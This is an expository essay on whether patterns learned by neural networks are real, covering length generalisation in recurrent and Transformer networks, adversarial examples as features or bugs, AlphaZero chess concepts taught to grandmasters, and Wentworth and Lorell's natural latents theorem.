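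Newer designs have the same kinds of difficulty. In *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units*, Pert, Alrajeh and Russo (2026) used the same string lengths on 21 tasks that need only a fixed number of states. On parity, the simple recurrent network and the LSTM both scored 100%, two kinds of Transformer scored 49.9%, and Gated DeltaNet, a recent alternative to the Transformer, scored 53.4%. Yet the simple recurrent network averaged only 82% on a task where the first symbol alone determines the answer, because it has to retain that symbol while processing the rest. When the task was to check brackets nested up to twelve deep, one kind of Transformer scored 98.7% and the LSTM 82.1%. So we can't rank these designs such that each one learns every pattern that the weaker ones learn.

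Pert and colleagues' own design combines neighbouring symbols in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on, which takes nine rounds for a string of 500 symbols. It scored 100% on 18 of the tasks and at least 99.9% on the other three after training on longer strings.

Small differences between rules can also affect what a learner can track. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) compares two languages. Strings in the first are built from the blocks "ab" and "bbaa" in any order, and strings in the second from "ab" and "aabb". Transformers trained on short strings can keep track of their place in long strings of the first language but not of the second.

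This is because Transformers of this kind keep track by counting. Suppose we count how many more a's than b's have appeared so far. In the first language, this difference and the next symbol always determine which position in which block we have reached. In the second, a "b" that arrives when the difference is one may end either "ab" or "aabb", and further counting can't separate the two cases.

Yang and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm that determines from a language's rules whether counting is enough. They tested its predictions on 125 languages by training networks on strings of up to 50 symbols and testing them on strings of up to 500. The networks stayed almost perfect on the languages where the algorithm predicted success, but their accuracy soon collapsed on the others.

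### Rules that short examples leave open

These failures don't show that Transformers can't represent the rules. *Simulating Weighted Automata over Sequences and Trees with Transformers* (2024) cites researchers who constructed networks, including Transformers, that compute parity. Training on short strings doesn't lead to such networks. Delétang and colleagues likewise say they can't rule out parameter settings that solve the tasks their networks failed.

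He and Wu (2026), in *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, explain why training on short strings can fail to determine the rule. They compare the problem to "quus", a rule invented by the philosopher Saul Kripke that agrees with addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. A child who has added only smaller numbers has no evidence against quus. Similarly, if a network's answer depends on a symbol's position, a string of 41 symbols contains a position that no string of 40 has. For every such network, another agrees with it on all the training strings but differs on some longer one.

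Their alternative is a learner that never reads a position and only detects whether two things are the same. To reverse a string, it moves a counter up one step for each input symbol and down one step for each output symbol. At each step, it retrieves the input from when the counter last had its present value, without reading that value. It meets only eight different situations, all of them in strings of two symbols, so short examples determine how it handles long ones. He and Wu built a memory of this kind from repeating cycles and trained only the network that controls it. Trained on strings of at most five symbols and then given larger cycles, the system reversed a string of a million symbols without error.

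He and Wu designed the memory by hand, so their result shows how much the right inductive bias can contribute, but not that any learner would develop it. The Transformers in these experiments had to answer without writing out intermediate steps, which He and Wu note extend what a Transformer can compute. The Transformers' failures therefore don't apply directly to language models that write out such steps before answering.

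### What "real for a learner" can mean

We can say that a pattern is real for a kind of learner if the data contain information that kind of learner can use. This is a relation between the data and a class of predictors, and nobody's opinion can change it. Engineers training a Transformer may be confident that it will learn to follow strings of "ab" and "aabb", but Yang and colleagues' algorithm can determine in advance that it won't.

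When one learner finds a pattern in data and another finds only noise, the first result is better evidence about the data. Xu and colleagues prove that if X and Y are independent, X has no usable information about Y for any class of predictors. So if X has usable information about Y for even one class, the two are related. If it has none for some class, they may still be related in a way that those predictors can't use, as when Y is the parity of X's bits and the predictors are linear. When the two observers of the pseudorandom digits disagree about whether there is a pattern, the one with the seed is right that there is, and the other just can't use it to predict the digits.

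This argument applies to the whole population, but learners see only samples. A large enough class of predictors can fit accidents in a sample and appear to find information where there is none. Xu and colleagues show that, for simple classes such as linear predictors, the possible error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so four times as much data halves it. For complex classes the error can be much larger, so we need to test the pattern on new data.

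We also have to decide which predictors belong to a learner's class. If we include every setting of a Transformer's parameters, strings hold usable information about their parity. If we include only the settings that training on short strings reaches, at least the longer strings hold none. Finzi and colleagues mention the second kind of class as one way to define a bounded observer. We would use the first class to ask what the design could represent and the second to ask what it will learn, and our interests determine which of these we ask but not the answer to either.

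## Are the features that only neural networks use real patterns?

Networks that recognise objects in photographs can fail in ways that no person would. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, describes a network that recognised a panda but called the same picture a gibbon, with 99.3% confidence, after a change to the pixels too small for people to notice. A picture altered in this way is called an adversarial example. Researchers at first blamed noise, supposing the network had memorised accidental details of its training photographs. But changes designed to fool one network often fooled others too, and led them to the same wrong answer.

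Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) offered another explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argued that photographs of gibbons share faint features that people can't see, and that networks use these features because they help classify images correctly. An adversarial change adds some of these features to a picture of a panda. If this is right, photographs contain patterns that networks detect and people can't see.

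### Faint features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any rule f that turns a picture x into a number. Suppose there are two classes of picture, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. With f scaled so that its average is 0, the feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above 0, meaning that f tends to be higher for the +1 class than for the −1 class. A useful feature is robust if this average stays above 0 even when an opponent alters every picture, within a set limit, in whatever way lowers y × f(x) the most. It is non-robust if the opponent can push the average below 0.

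A feature can be very reliable and still be non-robust. Suppose grey pictures of 10,000 pixels come in two classes, with an average pixel brightness of 128.4 in one class and 127.6 in the other. Each pixel varies independently around its class average with a standard deviation of 20 levels. Guessing the class from one pixel would be right about 50.8% of the time. The random variation mostly cancels out over 10,000 pixels, so a rule that adds up all the brightness values is right 97.7% of the time. But if an opponent shifts every pixel by 0.8 levels towards the other class, the picture looks almost the same and the rule is right only 2.3% of the time.

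Being easy to destroy doesn't make the feature in this example unreal. A name penciled inside a book is also easy to erase, but until someone erases it, we can use it to identify the book's owner.

### Training on the wrong labels

To show that real photographs contain useful features of this kind, Ilyas and colleagues needed a network that had learned from almost nothing else.

1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as cats, frogs and ships.
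2. For each training photograph, they picked a new class and altered the pixels slightly until the network put the photograph in that class.
3. They relabelled the photograph with the new class. To a person, the result was a picture of a cat with the label "ship".
4. They trained a new network from scratch on the relabelled photographs alone.
5. They tested the new network on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

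They chose the new class either at random or by a fixed rule that, for example, assigned every cat to the deer class. They also repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs. The table shows the networks' accuracy in the final test.

| Training photographs | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
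| Altered, new class chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. When the new class was random, the visible content of a photograph was almost unrelated to its label, so the network must have learned mainly from the faint changes. The fixed rule is a harder test because every training photograph that showed a cat was labeled "deer". A network that went by shape alone would therefore call every cat in the final test a deer and score 0%. The faint features pointed to the right class, and the network followed them over the shape 43.7% of the time.

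The final test matters because success in training proves little. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) cites experiments in which large networks perfectly learned randomly assigned labels, which they could only do by memorizing them. But the networks in the relabelling experiment succeeded on unaltered photographs. These photographs therefore contain information about their classes that networks can extract from the faint features and that people, as far as we know, can't.

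### Weaknesses peculiar to one network

Some adversarial examples have a different cause. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) first repeated the relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10 and got 62.0% with random classes and 33.4% with a fixed rule. They then trained several networks of the same design from different random starting points, and altered photographs so that one network changed its answer while the others kept theirs. New networks trained on these photographs scored 11.3% with random classes and 7.8% with a fixed rule, about what guessing would give.

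Crawford and colleagues call these examples adversarial bugs and regard them as blind spots of one network. The bugs are also easily undone. When the researchers flipped, cropped or slightly rotated the pictures and varied the colours, the attacked network returned to its original answer on 85.7% of the bugs, but kept the wrong answer on 95.1% of ordinary adversarial examples.

To see how common bugs are, Crawford and colleagues measured how far each successful attack on one network shifted the answers of the others, compared with the shift from swapping the photograph for a real one of the other class. When the attack could change each colour value by at most 3 levels out of 255, about 40% of successful attacks caused less than a tenth of that shift. At 8 levels, only 0.2% did. So very weak attacks often rely on bugs, while stronger ones almost always change features that the other networks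 also use. Crawford and colleagues think there is probably no sharp boundary between the two kinds.

The dispute over whether adversarial examples are bugs or features is largely settled, because some are bugs and others are features. Like the list of random labels, a bug fails the simplest test for being a pattern in photographs, since learning it doesn't help to classify new ones.

In adversarial training, a network learns from altered pictures with the correct labels until it stops relying on features that small changes can destroy. Ilyas and colleagues used such a network to make a set of pictures that kept only its robust features, and found that a second network trained on these pictures in the ordinary way resisted attacks quite well. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, the second network withstood weak attacks but was right only 2.0% of the time against changes of up to 8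 levels, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network. The second network had learned to use faint features that the pictures were not meant to contain.

Their explanation is that visible features are partly made up of faint ones, so a learner can break the same picture down into either kind. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon had already argued in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) that many non-robust features respond to small patterns entangled with the ones people see. The features a network uses therefore depend partly on its inductive bias, including bias from its training.

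### Do other learners use them?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, objected that Ilyas and colleagues had tried only one way of learning, in which the network receives a label with every picture. They argued that a truly useful feature should also help networks that learn without labels, and they tested three such methods. In contrastive learning, a network learns to give similar representations to two altered copies of one picture. In masked image modelling, it fills in hidden parts of a picture, and in diffusion, it removes added noise. After each kind of training, they fitted a simple linear classifier to the network's representations and measured how well it told the classes apart.

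The score for a set of features is the accuracy of a network trained on it, divided by the accuracy of a network trained in the same way on natural photographs. On CIFAR-10, when networks learned from labels, as in the original experiments, robust features scored 0.854 and non-robust features scored 0.823. Across all the learning methods, robust features scored at least 0.791, but non-robust features scored as low as 0.307. An adversarial example made for a network that had learned from labels usually fooled networks of other architectures that had also learned from labels, but rarely fooled a network of the same architecture that had learned by another method.

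Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for one kind of training. They compare these features to the meaningless marks that an attacker can add to training pictures so that a network links the marks with a class. Their results do show that non-robust features are much less widely shared than visible ones. But a method that trains without labels is unlikely to keep a faint trace that is useful mainly for predicting them. Its failure to use the trace, like the ophthalmologists' failure with the retinal photographs, is therefore weak evidence that the trace is absent.

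Agreement between networks can also mislead in the other direction. A network often has to record more features than it has numbers to record them with, and it can do so by superposition, which means giving each feature a direction in the space of its numbers and letting the directions overlap. Suppose a network has two numbers for three features, A, B and C. It can represent them as three arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If it then reads off how much of A is present, the result is

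A − ½B − ½C.

An attacker can now raise the reading for A without adding any A, simply by removing a little of B and C.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) tested this on an artificial task. The input was a list of numbers, each counting as evidence for one class, and the right answer was the class with the largest total, so the researchers could recalculate it after any attack. The network had to pass its information through fewer numbers than there were classes. The researchers calculated the most effective attack from how the network arranged the directions representing the classes, and an automatic search found nearly the same attack. The match between the two attacks was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 numbers and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

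An attack on one network fooled another in 5% of cases when their arrangements of feature directions differed most, and in 98% when the arrangements had become alike. Two networks can therefore share a weakness because they compress features in the same way, even though the attack adds nothing that belongs to the wrong class. So the transfer of attacks between networks is ambiguous evidence that the features are real patterns. The relabelling experiment is better evidence, because it ended with correct classifications of unmodified photographs.

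Stevinson and colleagues present superposition as one of several sufficient causes of adversarial examples. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, think it could in theory explain everything known about these examples, but concede that they can't isolate its effect in real networks.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connected the two explanations in a small model that had to store 100 features in 20 numbers and reconstruct them. Thirty of the features were strong and seventy were thirty times weaker. After adversarial training, the model had dropped exactly the seventy weak features at all four levels of sparsity tested. With ordinary training, it kept all 100 at two of those levels. The model is far simpler than an image classifier, but it shows why robustness is a poor test of whether a feature is real. Elimadi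 had put the weak features in the data, and adversarial training made the model ignore them.

### Lens flares and other artefacts

A feature may predict well without belonging to the object in the photograph. Buckner argues that researchers had considered only signal and noise and overlooked artefacts, which come from the method of observation or processing. Unlike noise, an artefact can be highly predictive. A lens flare, for example, shows where a light source is and how bright it is, although the glowing discs in the image were not in the scene. During a stay in Germany, Buckner had visual migraines only when cycling through one forest on sunny days. The jagged shapes they caused were a perfect sign of that forest, but they were not part of it.

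Buckner's mathematical example is the Gibbs phenomenon. We can approximate a signal that jumps suddenly from one value to another by adding up smooth waves. The sum overshoots beside the jump by about 9% of the jump's height, and adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump but doesn't eliminate it. The overshoot therefore shows where the jump is but gives the wrong value for the signal near it.

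Networks can produce artefacts in much the same way. Freeborn trained a small network on points from a smooth landscape with a hill and a crater. Networks of that type can represent only surfaces built from flat pieces, so the network learned roughly the right shape from the data but added edges that were not in the landscape, like those of a cut gemstone.

By Dennett's criterion, a lens flare is a real pattern in a photograph, since mentioning it shortens the description and helps to predict other pixels. We call it an artefact because it belongs partly to the camera, and we would be mistaken to take it for something in the scene. The question about faint image features is then whether they belong to the objects, to the way people made and collected the photographs, or to the network.

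Buckner adds that purposes affect what counts as an artefact. Most photographers try to avoid lens flares, but the director J. J. Abrams wanted them in his first *Star Trek* film. A feature also isn't an artefact just because people can't see it. Many birds have a kind of colour receptor that people lack, and plumage contrasts that only these birds can see may help to explain why a mating display works.

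Buckner suggests separating artefacts from features of the object by looking for the same feature with several different methods, as in Ladyman's triangulation, and by checking what happens when we intervene. Prediction on new data is a third test.

### Patterns in a dataset and patterns in the world

The first test depends on how the new data differ from the training data. Pizzochero and Ratti argue that their cancer network's success on unseen slides from the hospital that trained it is no evidence that it had found signs of cancer, because a network that relied on that hospital's way of staining tissue would have done just as well. The cancer network's success at the second hospital, where the staining was different, is better evidence.

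They also measured how far each slide from the second hospital was from the training slides in the network's representation, where 0 means identical to a training slide and 1 means completely unlike all of them. The typical distance was 0.11 for slides the network classified correctly and 0.19 for those it got wrong. Among the slides it classified correctly, the network was less confident about those further from the training slides. We should expect these results if the network succeeds where patterns from its training recur and fails where they don't.

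The staining pattern is also real, since it would help anyone identify which hospital a slide came from. We can call it a pattern in the dataset because it depends on how people prepared the data, whereas the signs of metastasis would be there however they stained the tissue.

The relabelling experiment has the same limitation as the slides from the first hospital. Its networks were tested only on photographs from the same collection as the training photographs, whether CIFAR-10 or Restricted ImageNet. Suppose most of the ship photographs came from one website, which compressed its pictures in a particular way. The compression would leave faint traces in both training and test photographs, and networks could use them to recognise ships, but only in that collection. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon count such accidental regularities as a separate kind of non-robust feature from those entangled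 with visible features. We can't tell from the 63.3% score how much each kind contributed.

The second test, use by other learners, gives a mixed result for the faint features. Networks with several architectures can learn them. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on relabelled photographs and found that those that learned most from the photographs were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples. But all five had learned from labels, and Li and colleagues found that networks trained by other methods use such features much less. People may have slight access to some of what networks respond to. Buckner describes a study in which people looked at pictures that were meaningless to them but that networks classified confidently. For most of the pictures, people guessed the network's answer more often than chance.

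For the third test, we should change the object and see whether the feature changes with it, just as we would heat a room to see whether a thermometer responds. Then we should change the camera or the file format and see whether the feature stays the same. Buckner intervenes on the feature instead when he says that the migraine is no part of the forest because treating it would change nothing among the trees. By that reasoning, a cat's ears would not be a feature of the cat, because painting them out of a photograph doesn't change the cat.

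The relabelling experiment altered the photographs and showed that networks' answers depend on the faint features. Crawford and colleagues also altered only pictures. Neither study changed the photographed objects, so neither shows whether the features would track the object. For the cancer slides, a laboratory could prepare neighbouring slices of the same tissue by both hospitals' methods. The network's answer should stay the same if it is based on the disease.

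Faint image features therefore pass the first test within their own collections and partly pass the second, but they have not yet been put to the third in its useful form. This makes them real patterns in the photographs, but does not show that they are patterns in cats and ships. Pizzochero and Ratti likewise take no position on whether the regularities in their own case that carry over from one hospital to another are causes in the world. Two hospitals in one country may share other things besides the disease, such as the make of their microscope scanners.

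### Chess ideas that people learned from a machine

Chess avoids part of this difficulty, because its rules fix everything that can happen in a game and there is no camera or stain to leave a trace. The program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than any person. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts could be read from its network, although it had never seen a human game.

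Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people lacked. They treated a concept as a direction v in the space of AlphaZero's internal numbers. Before it moves, AlphaZero searches through many possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with others that it rated lower. If z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's internal numbers at the same step of a preferred and a rejected continuation, they required

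v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, and chose the v that did this with as little weight on the network's numbers as possible. Other positions where the same v met these conditions served as examples of the concept.

They then applied two filters. The first kept a concept only if another learner could pick it up. The learner was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than one in five of the concept's positions. It trained on some examples of the concept and was tested on others, and it had to improve more than it did after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second kept a concept only if patterns in AlphaZero's games accounted for it better than patterns in human games did, which removed 27.1% of those left.

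Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the remaining concepts. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
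| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The four grandmasters' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Their scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, since the sample is small and the later puzzles may have been easier. The grandmasters may also have learned to look for stranger moves, rather than learning the particular concepts. All four studied AlphaZero's continuations, so there was no untaught group for comparison.

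The chess concepts do fairly well on the three tests. They helped to predict AlphaZero's choices in new positions, and those choices are a strong but imperfect guide to winning moves. An earlier version of AlphaZero could use the concepts, and four people, whose brains have little in common with its network, probably could too.

One of the puzzles also shows how a concept responds to intervention. The grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on a natural square immediately. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's move weakens Black's king, so a few moves later White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. If the pawn were still on its original square, White would be lost after the same sacrifice. The advantage depends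 on the position of the pieces, not on how AlphaZero or the grandmaster evaluates it.

Teaching such patterns is hard partly because nothing in AlphaZero's training required it to explain itself. In *Why We Care About Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue that people value short principles because they have to show others that they understand something and pass it on through conversation. Johannes Kepler reduced two decades of observations of the planets to three laws that a teacher can explain in one lesson. Queloz and Beckmann argue that a system trained only for accuracy will tend towards "opaque understanding", which predicts well but is too complicated for people to follow. Schut and colleagues got round the problem by teaching with examples, though they admit that it isn't obvious what the examples of a concept have in common. The grandmasters recognised familiar ideas in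 the examples, such as provoking a weakness or sacrificing material, combined in unfamiliar ways.

Freeborn's "fractured understanding" hypothesis may describe the same difficulty. According to Freeborn, networks often track real regularities, but in pieces that don't match the natural variables of their subject. One of AlphaZero's concepts might be a single idea for which chess players have no word, or a mixture of several ideas they already have. The grandmasters' scores fit both possibilities. Asking them to sort new, unlabeled puzzles by concept would help show whether they had acquired AlphaZero's categories or only learned to prefer its moves.

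## Must learners with different ontologies share some concepts?

The grandmasters may have been able to learn some of AlphaZero's concepts because both worked with the same board and rules. The natural abstraction hypothesis is a more general reason to expect learners to share concepts. It holds that most of what happens in one part of the world makes no difference to distant parts, and that a short summary captures whatever does. Learners of many kinds have to predict things at a distance, so they should use roughly the same summaries. John Wentworth, who developed the hypothesis, argues in *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* that something like this must often be true for science to work as it does.

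Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, give the example of a mouse running from a cat. The mouse can ignore how each of the cat's hairs moves, because noise soon washes out the effects, but it needs to know the cat's position and direction. So would almost any other animal nearby. They split the natural abstraction hypothesis into the claim that many different learners use similar abstractions, called universality, and the claim that these abstractions depend only on redundant information, meaning information that many parts of a system carry. For example, you can tell how fast a whole gear is spinning from any small patch of it, but you can't tell anything about the atoms on the far side from the jiggling of one atom.

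If universality is true, learners' ontologies differ mainly in which concepts each has picked up from a common stock. Someone who has never seen snow, for example, lacks the concept but will learn it from a few examples. If universality is false, two learners could predict the same world equally well using concepts that neither could translate into the other's. Biology has examples that support each view. Fruit flies, pigeons, turtles and macaques all have nerve cells that respond to lines at a particular angle, but these cells form a pinwheel pattern only in the visual cortex of some mammals.

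### Natural latents

A latent variable is a quantity, such as the bias of a coin, that a learner does not observe directly but posits to explain its observations. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one learner can be sure that another learner's latent variables contain its own.

Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of a system that a learner observes. A latent variable Λ is a natural latent over them if it meets two conditions.

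- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ. Once we know Λ, neither part tells us anything more about the other.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close to meeting both conditions. We can measure it from either of two well-separated chunks of the gas, and once we know it, the exact motions of the molecules in one chunk give us almost no information about those in the other.

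In most real cases the conditions hold only approximately, so we need to measure how far they are from holding exactly. The mediation error, ε_med, is the number of bits of information the parts still share once we know Λ. The redundancy error, ε_red, is the number of bits of uncertainty about Λ that may remain after we have seen one part.

Suppose we flip a coin 1,000 times, knowing nothing about its bias beforehand, and treat the first and last 500 flips as the two parts. Given the bias, all the flips are independent, so mediation holds exactly. Redundancy is harder to satisfy, because we can estimate the bias from 500 flips only to within about two percentage points. We can improve redundancy by rounding the bias to the nearest tenth. The rounded bias carries about 3.4 bits of information, and either half of the flips leaves about half a bit of it uncertain, mostly when the true bias is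 close to a boundary such as 0.45. But rounding makes mediation less exact. If we know only that the bias is about 0.4, we can still learn from the first half of the flips whether it is nearer 0.36 or 0.44, which helps us predict the second half. This error is also about half a bit. Finer rounding would reduce the mediation error and increase the redundancy error.

The parity of all 1,000 flips (whether the number of heads is odd or even) isn't even approximately a natural latent. The last 500 flips are almost equally likely to contain an odd or an even number of heads, so someone who has seen only the first 500 knows almost nothing about the parity of the whole. No amount of computing power would help, unlike in the earlier cases, where a linear learner failed to find a parity that was present in its data. Parity also fails mediation. Learning it makes the two halves more dependent, because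 we can then work out the parity of one half from the parity of the other.

### The translation theorem

Two learners, Alice and Bob, each have a model of two parts, X₁ and X₂. Their models make the same predictions about both parts but may use different latent variables, Λᴬ and Λᴮ, each of which mediates between the parts. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Λᴬ is a natural latent, it is a function of Λᴮ, so anyone who knew the value of Λᴮ could in principle work out the value of Λᴬ. When the conditions hold exactly, the proof takes four steps.

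1. By redundancy, there are functions f₁ and f₂ such that Λᴬ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) with probability one. Bob makes the same predictions as Alice, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal in his model too.
2. Fix any possible value of Bob's latent variable. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent given this value, and therefore so are f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂).
3. For any value v, let q be the probability that f₁(X₁) = v, given the value we fixed. Since the two functions always agree, q is also the probability that f₂(X₂) = v, and the probability that both equal v. But they are independent, so the probability that both equal v is q × q. Hence q = q².
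4. Only 0 and 1 equal their own squares, so each v has a probability of 0 or 1. The probabilities add up to one, so exactly one v is certain. Bob's latent variable therefore determines Alice's.

The proof uses only the redundancy of Alice's latent variable and the mediation of Bob's, so Bob may know more than Alice. He might track both the coin's bias and the year on it, and she could then recover only part of his latent variable from hers. If both latent variables are natural, each determines the other.

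Wentworth and Lorell suggest that the theorem could help scientists choose concepts that will survive a change of theory. If an old theory predicts two parts of the world correctly, and a new one explains everything that connects those parts, then the new theory can express any natural latent over them, whatever else it adds. They have in mind pairs like Newton's theory and general relativity.

When the conditions hold only approximately, the theorem limits how uncertain we can be about Alice's latent variable once we know Bob's:

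H(Λᴬ | Λᴮ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

Here ε_med is the mediation error of Bob's latent variable and ε_red is the redundancy error of Alice's. In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then repeats this with the same coin. The two batches agree unless the coin is almost fair, and ε_red is 0.058 bits. The bias mediates exactly (ε_med = 0), so by the theorem, someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side is in the majority. By direct calculation, the uncertainty is about 0.04 bits.

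The limit is less reassuring when Alice and Bob both care about the size of the bias. Suppose Alice rounds it to the nearest tenth and Bob rounds it down to a tenth. For our 1,000 flips, the theorem allows about 1.5 bits of uncertainty about Alice's value once we know Bob's. The actual uncertainty is one bit, because Bob's "0.4" could be Alice's 0.4 or 0.5. That is a large share of the 3.4 bits in Alice's value, even though Alice and Bob differ only in how they round. Dividing the flips into more parts would weaken the guarantee, because the errors add up over the parts. Wentworth and Lorell therefore recommend using a few large parts.

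They also prove that only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee. Her latent variable must be a function of every mediator Bob might use. X₁ is itself a mediator, because once we know X₁, learning X₂ adds no information about it. So Alice's latent variable must be a function of X₁ and, by the same reasoning, of X₂, which is the redundancy condition.

This proof lets Bob use a complete record of one part as his latent variable. Few real learners would use a list of 500 flips as a concept, so the theorem doesn't rule out that learners with similar inductive biases share many concepts that aren't natural latents. For example, people agree fairly well about which babies are cute, perhaps because they react alike. Alice couldn't infer from such agreement that a learner built differently would share the concept.

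### What Alice and Bob already share

The guarantee depends on assumptions that differences in sensors, training or architecture can break. One is that Alice and Bob observe the same X₁ and X₂. They can differ about everything else, but a bat and a human in the same room don't have the same data about any part of it. This can be avoided by imagining a third learner who receives both the bat's echoes and the human's view, and treats them as X₁ and X₂. A natural latent over these would be something the learner could recover from either one, such as the position of a cupboard. This redundancy is close to Ladyman's triangulation.

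The theorem also requires Alice and Bob to agree in their predictions, which differences in training or architecture can prevent. The LSTM and the Transformer trained on the same short strings but gave different answers about long ones. Dennett's Jones and Brown also fall outside the theorem, because they make conflicting predictions about Ella. The theorem better fits his other example, in which two people predict a machine's behaviour equally well but think it is running different programs. If each of their accounts explains everything that connects two parts of the machine's behaviour, both accounts must determine any natural latent over those parts, so anything they still disagree about is not such a latent.

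Each latent variable must also mediate, meaning that it accounts for all of the connection between the parts, and a learner with limited memory might explain only some of that connection. A learner could also predict well without forming any compact summary of what the parts have in common.

The most contentious assumption is probably that learners agree on how to divide the data into parts. Chan and colleagues illustrate it with two particles that are always either both to the right of some point or both to the left. Suppose they sit about ten centimetres from the point, and each wobbles independently by about one centimetre. Which side they are on is a natural latent of the two positions, because either position reveals it and the wobbles are independent. But we can also describe the particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them. The centre of mass still reveals the side,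 but the distance doesn't, and if the wobbles follow bell curves of the same width, the two new variables are independent. They have no natural latent except a constant, although they carry the same information as the two positions.

Wentworth replied in a comment on Chan and colleagues' post that some ways of dividing up the world are better than others because of how the world is structured. He argued that causes act locally, so it makes little sense to use variables that mix distant patches of space, and how we describe the inside of a single patch doesn't affect the result. A co-author of the post answered that physicists reasonably describe large collections of particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it. Many small local changes of description can also add up to one that mixes everything.

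Another participant, a physicist, supported grounding the choice in space. He was working on how to divide a quantum state into branches, where the same problem arises, and he called spatial locality about as fundamental a constraint as physics has. His former adviser, Wojciech Zurek, is interested in quantities that many separate systems record, partly because such redundancy may explain how different observers come to agree. Locality is a good reason for learners that move through space to divide the world in similar ways. It is less helpful for data with no obvious spatial layout, such as a list of share prices or a network's internal numbers.

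### Knowing and computing

The theorem is about what Bob's latent variable determines, which can include things Bob can't work out from it. The earlier list of random eight-digit strings, each followed by a ninth digit that gives its parity, is an example. If X₁ is the first eight digits and X₂ the ninth, parity is an exact natural latent, because either part determines it and they have nothing else in common. Bob could use the eight digits themselves as his latent variable. By the theorem, parity is then a function of those digits, but if Bob is a linear learner he can't compute it.

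Chan and colleagues raise the same problem using functions that are easy to compute and very hard to reverse. Two learners might have concepts that contain exactly the same information but be unable to translate one into the other in any practical amount of time. Wentworth accepted this criticism and said it had become the main subject of his work. The 2025 theorem still places no limit on how hard the translation can be, so concepts can count as translatable under it even when the translation is infeasible to compute.

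They also objected that the theory gave no definite results for finite distances. Far enough from a gear, its rotation is as irrelevant as the motion of its atoms, so a theory about what remains relevant at infinite distance leaves out most things we care about. The 2025 theorem largely answers this objection, because it applies to two finite parts and allows for errors.

The theorem has two other gaps. First, a gear's rotation speed and temperature are both redundant, but the theorem treats them as a single latent variable. The pair "speed plus temperature" and "speed minus temperature" contains the same information, so the theorem's conditions don't explain why we have separate concepts of speed and temperature. Second, the theorem shows what follows if Alice has a natural latent, but not that learners will acquire one. Wentworth and Lorell give an informal reason to expect that they will.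 A natural latent is the smallest latent variable that mediates between the parts and the largest that is redundant, so learners that can store little information should favour it, as should learners that can't rely on any single input. This is plausible, but the universality claim still needs evidence from actual learners.

### Learners that nearly agree

Learners that train on different samples will rarely make identical predictions. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) studies whether learners whose predictions are equal or nearly equal must have similar internal structure. A transducer is a machine with hidden states. At each step it receives an action, produces an output and moves to a new state, possibly at random. Its interface is the probability of each sequence of outputs given each sequence of actions, which is everything an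 outsider could predict about it.

One transducer reduces to another if merging some of its states gives the other's behaviour at every step. For example, a machine that prints 0101… by cycling through four states reduces to a two-state machine that prints the same sequence, because we can merge the first state with the third and the second with the fourth. Cifuentes also allows reductions with an error, where 0 means that the probabilities match exactly at each step and 1 allows any mismatch.

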